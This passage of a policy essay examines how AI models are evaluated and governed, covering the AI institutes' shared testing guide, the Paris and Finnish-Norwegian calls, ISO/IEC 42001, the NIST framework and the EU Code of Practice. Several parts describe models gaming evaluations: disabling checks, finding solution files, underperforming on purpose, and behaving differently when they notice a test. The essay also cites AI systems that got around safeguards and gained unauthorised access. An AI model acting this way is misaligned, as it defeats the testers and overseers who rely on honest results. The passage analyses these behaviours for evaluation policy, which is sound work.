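The evaluation protocol specifies which questions to include, how to word them, how to query the model and how to score its answers. The network's three principles for designing it are comparability, external validity and cost control.

Making results comparable takes the most care. Evaluators should always grade every model by the same criteria, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on what they are testing. Identical prompts are necessary for comparing how models respond to a particular prompt, but they can make a comparison of capabilities unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another.

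External validity means that test conditions should resemble actual use as far as practical. A test of a customer service assistant, for instance, should use the kinds of exchanges customers have with it.

Cost control means weighing the number of questions and attempts against the budget. Small evaluators often have little money or computing power, and the network leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice. According to AISI's summary, a companion paper on this problem by the French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to work out which decision the results will inform and what finding would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these show a signal.

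### Drawing out what the model can do

Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, settings and other parts of the protocol until the test shows what the model can do at the level the evaluator wants to measure. Too little elicitation makes the model look weaker than it is, while too much careless elicitation fits the protocol to the particular questions and makes the score misleading.

The network describes reporting results on the same questions used for tuning as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To prevent it, the network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator uses two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 percent for refining the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only once, for the final score.

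Reserving questions for the final score makes that score less precise. If a model gets half of a certain kind of question right, its score on a benchmark of 200 such questions has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. If the evaluator reserves a quarter of them for the final score, only 50 questions count and the margin grows to about fourteen points. Two evaluators who each drew their own 50 questions could easily report 43 and 57 percent for the same model. The network concedes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions in each set is usually what matters.

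Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and rejected, how much reasoning they allowed the model, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Outsiders can then judge whether the test was fair.

### Running and debugging

Before a full run, the evaluator should try the test on a small part of the data. During the run, the evaluator should save the model's complete inputs and outputs, along with the version of the model, the host, the code and all the settings. The network argues that an average score alone is not enough because nobody could later check how it was produced.

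Evaluators also use the logs to find out what went wrong. A model may score well by cheating, for instance by searching for the answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, or disabling a check that its work fails. It may also refuse a question, so that the score reflects its safeguards rather than its ability. When there are too many transcripts to read, evaluators can have another language model scan them, but they should check a sample of its findings against human labels.

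The guide gives less help with evaluation awareness, which is when a model notices signs that it is being tested and behaves differently. Evaluators should report when the model mentions the test, but a model that doesn't mention it may still have noticed. Measuring this unspoken awareness is still an open research problem, so an evaluator could follow every step in the guide and still get a result that doesn't hold in ordinary use.

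### What came from Washington, London and Singapore

Much of the guide's structure comes from a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI and wrote the AI Risk Management Framework. The draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. The network's three protocol principles follow the draft, and the guide refers evaluators to it about ten times, for detail on nearly every step. Ten governments and their institutes were therefore building on a US document that was still an initial public draft when the network cited it.

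The network departed from the draft in places. It uses AISI's term "capability elicitation" instead of NIST's "performance optimisation" for drawing out a model's abilities, and it refers evaluators to AISI's elicitation protocol for the three-way split. For further advice on grading and on fitting tests to a business purpose, it points them to a starter kit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

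The borrowing here is open, unlike in Naver's framework, where the evidence of copying was a pair of unusual numbers. The guide's bibliography also shows who did some of it. AISI and CAISI staff wrote a paper together on analysing test logs, which the guide recommends. Maia Hamin, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier co-written CAISI's article on cheating in agent evaluations, which the guide also cites. Cozmin Ududec of AISI co-wrote at least seven of the 27 works in the bibliography. This fits the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, since a small group of specialists is deciding what counts as proper testing in several countries at once.

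Agreement among researchers who write papers together and cite one another is weaker evidence that the methods work than agreement among independent researchers would be. Some of the advice, such as keeping the final questions separate, is good statistical practice regardless of who recommends it. But the guide includes no trial comparing evaluators who followed it with evaluators who did not.

### What the guide leaves out

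The network excludes several kinds of test:

- Agent evaluations, in which the model uses tools to carry out long tasks.
- Tests of safeguards, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- Propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.
- Human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with the model's help and without it, using a web search for example.
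- Assessments that need specialists to judge whether a model works at a professional level.
- Open-world evaluations, a newer field.

It also gives no advice on building new tests or interpreting results.

Frontier safety frameworks depend heavily on tests that the common guide excludes. G42's biological threshold concerns what a person with introductory biology experience could do with the model's help, which only an uplift study would measure directly. Thresholds for automated AI research call for agent evaluations. The guide covers the part of testing that is easiest to standardise, so a developer's most important safety decisions may rest on methods that still differ between institutes.

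The network covered automated tests before agents because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, and because many of the practices also apply to agents. For agent testing, the guide refers readers to NIST, METR and academic papers. Members met in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and talked with people from industry and civil society about the difficulties of testing agents. AISI says agents are a particular focus for the next guidance.

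Two other institutes published work on questions that the guide leaves open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but should withhold dangerous details, such as data on chemical or biological weapons or ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

### Access to company models

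A common method is of little use for testing a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, if the developer refuses access.

In the United States, CAISI works through voluntary agreements. It signed the first, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. An executive order of June 2026 provides for government review of models before release, but companies can choose whether to take part.

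Britain also relies on companies' consent, which it would need less if it had a legal right of access. In 10 Downing Street's release of 1 December 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models. He had also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks they saw in their own research.

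Voluntary access gives the developer expert testing and lets the institute see models early. But the developer can narrow the terms or withdraw, so an institute that depends on its goodwill has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an institute is holding back, because they do not see the findings it leaves out.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The leaders of Finland and Norway argued for common standards to other governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, carried 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. No company signed, and neither did the United States, China, the United Kingdom,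 France or Japan, although the text remained open to other leaders.

The call cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It then makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
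2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The first request is strongly worded, but the call asks companies to write the mandatory tests into their own protocols, which they can rewrite, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Leaders who signed the call did not commit to a deadline, budget or specific law, so it would be difficult to show that any of them had broken their word.

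### The Paris Call

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers, most of them by video. Companies also signed the resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI, which had graded the companies' frameworks. Google and Meta did not sign, though both had signed the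 White House Accord in September. China and the United States did not sign either, even though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

The signatories made three groups of commitments. Under the first, they will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. They also recognise that NAAIMES can help make methods and results comparable across countries. This recognition gives the institutes' technical work political backing, but no money or powers.

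The second group concerns responsibility. Signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise that their laws need to make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

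The third group covers information sharing and early warning, and its language is mostly weaker. Signatories recognise the value of better arrangements for reporting serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments do commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns about systemic risks.

The promise on outside testing has the most qualifications. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets AISI or CAISI test some of its models could keep this promise without changing anything. The promise of strict compliance is firmer, but it applies only where a national authority has a standard.

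The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc said it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. But the Paris Call goes further than the Finnish-Norwegian one, because companies took on commitments of their own. An outsider could check whether the repository exists or whether a developer has published a model's known risks.

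### Who signed, and what followed

The Dutch government's list, published on Government.nl, differs from the Canadian one: it adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the six governments and omits Sakana AI. The Canadian list is probably right. The Egyptian outlet El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan had decided not to sign because no particular approach should be prejudged at this stage. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, also reported that Japan's prime minister did not sign.

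A mix-up between attending and signing would explain the Dutch list. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the participants, according to the Élysée, as the leaders of Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, the United Kingdom, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. With France as host, these are exactly the nine governments on the Dutch list. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Burnham joined the call, but not that he signed.

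The wording differs too. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the areas that need immediate results, and the Canadian version doesn't.

The lists from Helsinki and Ottawa show how the ten members of the institutes' network responded:

| Network member | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | No |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| European Union | Signed by the Commission's president | No |
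| France | No | Signed |
| Japan | No | No |
| Kenya | Signed | No |
| Singapore | Signed | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No |
| United States | No | No |

Of the network's members, only Canada signed both calls, and four signed neither. Finland and Norway, the governments behind the September call, do not belong to the network. Five of the six governments that signed the Paris Call had already signed the September call, and the sixth was the host. Fifteen countries that signed in September did not sign in Paris, possibly because many of them had no leader at the meeting.

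A government that has not signed does not necessarily oppose common testing. Britain, for example, seems to want an agreement of its own. It takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. In 10 Downing Street's release, he also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Japan wants to host an international AI summit as soon as it can.

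## The ISO and NIST standards for managing AI risk

While the AI institutes worked on how to test models, ISO and NIST wrote standards for how organisations should manage AI, whether they build models or only use them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements that auditors can certify a company against. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance with no certification. Companies have used both to reassure buyers and reduce legal risk.

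### How the joint committee makes a standard

ISO and IEC share an AI committee, SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, so companies have no vote of their own. Participating members vote on drafts, while observing members can only comment. In its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), the committee reported 65 national bodies, 40 of them participating, and more than 800 experts.

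ISO divides the making of a standard into six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote for three months on whether to start | A simple majority of participating members, at least five of which nominate experts |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes drafts | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | National bodies comment and vote on a draft | Consensus on the technical content |
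| Enquiry | All ISO members comment and vote for three months | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All ISO members vote yes or no on the final text for two months | The same as at the enquiry stage |
| Publication | ISO's Central Secretariat issues the text | None |

The limit on negative votes gives countries outside the committee some power. If all 40 participating members vote, 30 for and 10 against, the draft easily meets the two-thirds requirement. But if 12 other countries also vote and four object, 14 of the 52 votes (27 percent) are negative, and the draft goes back to the committee.

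Developing an ISO standard can take up to 36 months under the default timetable, according to a training document from Standard Norge, Norway's standards body, though the shortest route takes nine. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee, SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2019 and approved the project a year later. The standard was published 38 months after that. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the drafting, in November 2022, and by 2024 SC 42 was amending its standards to cover generative AI.

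### Who takes part and who pays

Experts in a working group act as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. ISO estimates that its Central Secretariat accounts for only about a fifth of the total cost of its standards work. National members' dues and sales of standards help fund ISO itself. Organisations that run projects or lend experts bear most of the remaining cost, including the experts' travel and the time they spend on drafts. An employer with a standards team can therefore have far more influence than a charity or a university department.

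Large multinationals supply most of the participants in standards work, while experts from non-governmental organisations, small firms and universities struggle to keep up, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025). The country an expert is listed under may not be their employer's. SC 42's records list its chair, Wael William Diab, under the United States, but he was a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei when the American National Standards Institute quoted him in *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

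Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have liaison status with SC 42, which lets them follow the committee's documents and contribute without a vote. Associations of certifiers have it too, including the Independent International Organization for Certification, which became a liaison in April 2022. At its next meeting, that autumn, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on starting a standard for certifiers, which became ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers had access to the committee when the work began, though this doesn't prove that they asked for the standard.

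Company staff often know the technology better than the other people drafting the standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes most of SC 42's members as general standards organisations without deep expertise in AI. It warns that companies could capture the process, and proposes that AI safety institutes advise the national bodies. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published by the legal and policy site Just Security, argues that industry participants have an incentive to keep specifications loose. The finished standards are also expensive, which makes them harder for outsiders to criticise. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) reports that the fourteen AI standards ISO had issued by summer 2022 cost about $2,500 in total.

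This process could still be useful for AI safety. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that standards turn loosely described practices into precise ones that new companies can adopt and lawmakers can cite. US law also gives genuine standards work special antitrust protection, so rival laboratories can cooperate with less legal risk. But one commenter on their post, who had written an earlier report on standards, thought that they have difficulty influencing the most advanced developers and mostly spread good practice from those developers to everyone else. The leading developers' own practices, such as frontier safety frameworks, also change much faster than a committee can vote.

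### What a 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews an organisation uses to run some part of its work. It follows the same template as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company certified to those can reuse much of its paperwork. Besides the general requirements, it lists 38 controls under nine objectives (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026), covering matters such as data, transparency and suppliers. A company must assess the risks of its AI and, where a system could seriously affect people or society, assess that impact too.

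ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. If a firm sold an assistant that answers questions about medicines, an auditor would check that a named person is responsible for the assistant, that the firm has assessed the danger of wrong doses, and that it reviews its precautions on schedule. If the firm decided that one wrong dose in a thousand was tolerable and documented its reasons, the auditor could pass the firm. A tester running an evaluation would instead ask the assistant a few thousand questions and count the wrong doses.

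In *What boards should demand from AI*, Legara explains to company directors that an auditor can check either an organisation's management practices or whether a specific model performs within approved limits. A 42001 certificate comes from an audit of management practices. The legal analysis in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. It can, however, serve as evidence of due care in a negligence suit, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to want one even if engineers think it changes little.

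The company also chooses which activities to have certified. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, announced a certificate covering four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock, but not how the other developers trained or tested their models. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year. AWS reports that it passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

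### Checking the certifiers

Companies pay the certification bodies that audit them, so someone has to check the certifiers. National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assess whether certifiers are competent and independent. They also recognise each other's decisions so that a certificate issued in one country is accepted in others.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. It adds to an older standard for all bodies that certify management systems, mostly on the competence of auditors. BSI, the British standards body, says in its catalogue entry, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), that a new certification market needs specific criteria for staff.

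Certification began before those criteria were ready. Amazon announced its certificate eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared, so its certifier worked without a published international standard for what auditors of AI management had to know. Other certifiers gained accreditation later. Canada's accreditor approved its first AI management certifier in 2025, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025). Legara writes that auditors' knowledge of machine learning and bias remains uneven even with the new standard.

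BSI represents Britain on SC 42, sells copies of ISO 42001 and certifies companies against it. ISO's rules and separate accreditation limit how BSI can use that position, but it gains from demand for 42001 in all three roles. Consultants gain too. When KPMG (2026) announced that its Canadian firm had been certified, a partner said the experience had given it insights to share with clients facing the same questions.

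### How many companies have one

The best count of ISO 42001 certificates should come from the ISO Survey, which covered the standard for the first time in its 2025 edition. The survey counts certificates that are valid at the end of the year and were issued by certifiers with recognised accreditation. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), published by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, reports 1,611,729 certificates for the quality standard ISO 9001 and 739,390 for the environmental standard ISO 14001. Accreditors and certifiers both benefit from a growing market, but the survey has a stated method and cut-off date.

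The worldwide figure of "fewer than 400" organisations certified to 42001 has a weaker basis. Vietnam Investment Review carried it in October 2026 in a press release from Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology firm that had just been certified. Aventra gave no source, and a low number makes its own certificate look more exclusive. If the figure is roughly right, there was one 42001 holder for about every 1,850 ISO 14001 certificates. Certifiers have the opposite incentive, to make certification look normal. BSI's head of quality, quoted in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, said the AI certification landscape was "becoming crowded".

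Counts from public registers also have gaps. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require the certifiers it accredits to use CertSearch, an international database of certificates, and warns that voluntary uploads may break German accreditation law. CertSearch could therefore be missing certificates from German certifiers.

Among frontier developers, Amazon and Anthropic hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) dates Anthropic's to January 2025 and calls it the first, but that is wrong if Amazon announced its own two months earlier. The handbook also lists IBM's Granite models as certified. When METR indexed the frontier safety frameworks, IBM had published only a summary of existing practices, so a company can hold a 42001 certificate without having set any threshold for dangerous capabilities.

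Amazon's and Anthropic's dates are too close together to suggest that one copied the other, because preparing for certification normally takes months. Both sell to large businesses, whose purchasing departments already ask for ISO certificates in information security. The two companies may have been responding to demand from the same customers, especially since Amazon sells Anthropic's models.

### NIST's voluntary framework

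The US Congress told NIST in 2020 to write a voluntary framework for AI risk. NIST asked for public comments in July 2021, circulated drafts, and published the first version as a free document eighteen months later. ISO/IEC 42001 took more than twice as long to go from project approval to publication.

The framework describes four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture.
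- Map means describing a system, its purpose and the people it could harm.
- Measure means testing and tracking the risks.
- Manage means deciding which risks to treat first, and acting on them.

Each function lists outcomes, for example that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience. NIST doesn't set a passing score or a level of tolerable risk, so a bank and a toy maker can both use the framework and reach different decisions. A company would have to look elsewhere for detailed testing methods, for instance to the NIST draft on benchmarks that the AI institutes used.

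Comparison tables, which NIST calls crosswalks, made the framework easier to adopt. Each row pairs a NIST outcome with the matching passage in another document. NIST has published tables for a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and Japan's guidelines for business. A company that has done the work for one document can use the tables to see what remains for the others. Researchers and consultants also produce crosswalks, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* tries to merge NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act into a single scheme. But a row shows only that two documents cover the same subject, so a company that has met the NIST outcome on security may still lack the records an ISO auditor would ask for.

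Governments also used the NIST framework in purchasing. In September 2023 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to base their guidelines for buying generative AI partly on it. That November, US senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced a bill to require federal agencies and their AI suppliers to follow the framework, but it did not pass. Private buyers can also use the framework's four headings as a questionnaire for suppliers, so that neither side has to write its own list.

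State lawmakers then gave companies a legal reason to follow the NIST framework, without making it compulsory. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation itself, if it otherwise complied with the latest version of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Texas passed a similar protection in 2025 for companies that discover a violation through their own review process and substantially comply with NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework.

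Because the states referred to the latest version, their protections also depend on a text they don't control. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. If NIST does so, the edit will change what a company in Texas has to comply with. O'Keefe and colleagues describe incorporation by reference as a common way for private standards to enter US law. One of its advantages is that standards are quicker to update than statutes, but here that would let a federal agency change what a state law means in practice.

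It is hard to measure how closely companies follow the framework because there are no certificates to count. Microsoft organised its first Responsible AI Transparency Report, in 2024, around NIST's functions. This is good evidence that the framework's vocabulary has spread, but weaker evidence that practice has changed, since a company can easily sort its existing work under new headings.

### What ISO 14001 can and cannot predict

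Companies have earned the same kind of certificate for three decades under ISO 14001, the environmental standard first published in 1996. It too sets requirements for management and lets each company choose its own performance targets, so a certified factory may pollute more than an uncertified one.

Political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, used ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, to test whether the effect of trade on environmental practice depends on where a country's exports go. The usual fear is that exporters cut environmental spending to keep prices low. The study followed 108 countries over seven years and compared the spread of certificates in each country with how widely firms in its export markets had adopted the standard, weighted by how much the country sold to each market.

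Trade encouraged certification if a country's major export markets had already adopted ISO 14001. This pattern fits firms competing for business, with some coercion by powerful customers. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified, and a parts maker with one or two big customers could hardly refuse. But national totals cannot show why each firm acted. Exporters could also have learned from foreign partners that an environmental management system saved money, which would produce the same pattern.

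Potoski and Prakash also studied whether certified firms performed better. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) covered about 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with air pollution law. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others. Cleaner firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, so the researchers controlled for earlier emissions and compliance, and modelled the decision to join. These methods reduce the problem but cannot remove every hidden difference between firms that volunteer and firms that don't.

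An average benefit can also hide decoupling, where certified facilities don't fully implement the standard. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities varied in how thoroughly they applied ISO 14001, and that the thorough ones had better environmental results than those that applied it poorly. A customer could not tell these facilities apart by their certificates, which were the same.

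The finding about customers probably applies to AI too. Aventra advertises its certificate as a way for clients to skip months of supplier checks and expand more easily into tightly regulated markets. A small supplier with large corporate clients is in a similar position to the parts maker. Customers put less pressure on a frontier developer, because its best models have few alternatives and a buyer that insists on a certificate may have to settle for a less capable product. ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore spread furthest among companies that build on other developers' models.

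There is much less reason to expect the finding about performance to hold for AI. American regulators already limited air pollution, inspected factories and collected emissions data, so a management system helped firms meet limits that applied whether or not they were certified. Researchers could compare certified and uncertified plants by the same measure. AI risk has no common measure like tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and many AI risks have no legal limit, so even a certified developer that manages its risks diligently is working toward targets it chose for itself.

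## The European Union's Code of Practice and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets legal duties, with fines for companies that breach them, whereas companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001 choose their own targets. But the Act describes many of these duties in general terms. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through the economy or society. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must make them accurate and allow people to oversee them. Lawmakers left others to decide which tests are good enough and how accurate a system has to be. A Code of Practice provides this detail for general-purpose models. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide it for high-risk systems, but they are late.

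### Who writes the details

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 developers, academics, rights holders and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Under *Article 56* of the Act, the Code was due by 2 May 2025, but the experts delivered it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. If there had been no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could have written common rules itself, so developers had a reason to help shape the Code.

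Harmonised standards come from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Commission formally asked the two bodies for standards on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. National standards bodies nominate the experts who draft the texts, then comment and vote on the drafts, much as in ISO's AI committee. A cooperation agreement between CEN and ISO lets the committee build on ISO texts. A finished standard has legal effect only after the Commission assesses it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

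The Code and the standards differ in legal weight. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the recital, or explanatory passage, that sets out the options:

| Route | Who writes the rules | What a company gains by following them |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consulting developers and others | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance |
| Harmonised standard | JTC 21, at the Commission's request | A presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers |
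| Other adequate means | The company itself | Nothing in advance; it has to convince the regulator |

A presumption of conformity means that a company counts as compliant unless the authorities can show otherwise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on developers, says that following the Code gives companies this presumption, but the recital reserves it for harmonised standards. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in another way.

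### What a developer has to test

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. The experts responsible for the chapter assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to use its powers to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

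A developer that signs the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. For each risk, it gathers background information, evaluates the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but for the four named risks these must include measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached.

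Developers can run light tests during development, but must complete the full process before putting a model on the market. They then send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

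Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer might, for example, test whether a model can break into company networks by having it attack 20 practice networks.

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. If the model succeeds on eight networks in one run, luck may explain part of the score. The developer can add networks, repeat the runs and check that the solutions were not in the training data.
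- External validity, which the AI institutes' guide also asks for, means that the result holds outside the test. Practice networks without defenders could make the model look more dangerous than it is, while tools worse than those of real hackers could make it look safer. The developer can document these differences.
- Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. The developer can give the AI Office its test files and settings, or have an independent team repeat the test.

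Realism and reproducibility can conflict. A fixed quiz may reveal little about real attacks. Having skilled testers improvise is more realistic but harder to reproduce. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, so a developer cannot rely on quizzes alone.

When testing a model, developers must also draw out at least as much of its ability as likely misusers could, and guard against it deliberately underperforming. Their testers need relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years' experience, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

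### Where the three criteria came from

Eight months before the Code appeared, the working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) proposed the same three criteria for evaluations in the EU, plus a fourth. Its intended readers included the chairs of the Code's working groups. The two texts define reproducibility almost identically, but this is weak evidence that the Code drew on the paper, which cites an earlier source for its definition. The examples are stronger evidence, since both texts recommend "controlling for confounding variables and mitigating spurious correlation". The Code most likely drew on the paper, though a shared source could also account for the phrase.

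The fourth criterion, portability, did not become one of the Code's main requirements. A portable test is easy for different organisations to run on their own equipment. Paskov and colleagues cited the British institute's Inspect software as a starting point. Without portability, two companies could each run rigorous, reproducible tests whose scores nobody can compare. Paskov and colleagues also wanted a vetted group of independent researchers to keep the testing standards up to date. The Signatory Taskforce that now works on applying the Code consists of the signatories and is chaired by the AI Office.

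### Outside evaluators

By default, independent outside evaluators must also assess the model for each systemic risk. They need expertise in the risk and good information security, and they must not depend on the developer financially or operationally. The developer must give them enough access, information and time.

The first of two exceptions is for a model that is at least as safe as one already on the market. The developer has to support this claim with benchmark scores and an analysis of possible harms. A model released before the Code's publication can serve as the comparison, even if nobody assessed it under the Code. This exception is of little use for a new frontier model, whose scores will normally be higher.

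The second exception is for developers that search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must explain this in their report and allow for the extra uncertainty. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that few evaluators are qualified, so this could happen often. A developer could also use the exception after making evaluators an unattractive offer, because the Code does not set a minimum fee.

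After release, the developer must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those of the AI institutes, whose access to unreleased models often depends on the developer's willingness to grant it.

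The Code's independent evaluators check a developer's model rather than how the company manages risk. The Code mentions outside assurance of risk management only "as appropriate", so a signatory could hand its model testing to independent evaluators without letting anyone but the AI Office examine its decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

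### How the Code compares with company practice

The Code builds on the companies' frontier safety frameworks, with their thresholds and matching safeguards, but adds several things that most of the frameworks lacked. The right-hand column combines METR's comparison with the scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Subject | Code of Practice | Twelve company frameworks in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
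| Drawing out a model's abilities | Required, with the best available methods | Seven commit to it |
| Outside tests before release | Required, with two exceptions | Among the three leaders, OpenAI tests this way if it thinks it warranted; Anthropic's yearly outside review covers procedures |
| Executive in charge of risk | Part of the model arrangement, and separate from research and products | Eight score zero |
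| Internal audit | Part of the model arrangement | Seven score zero |

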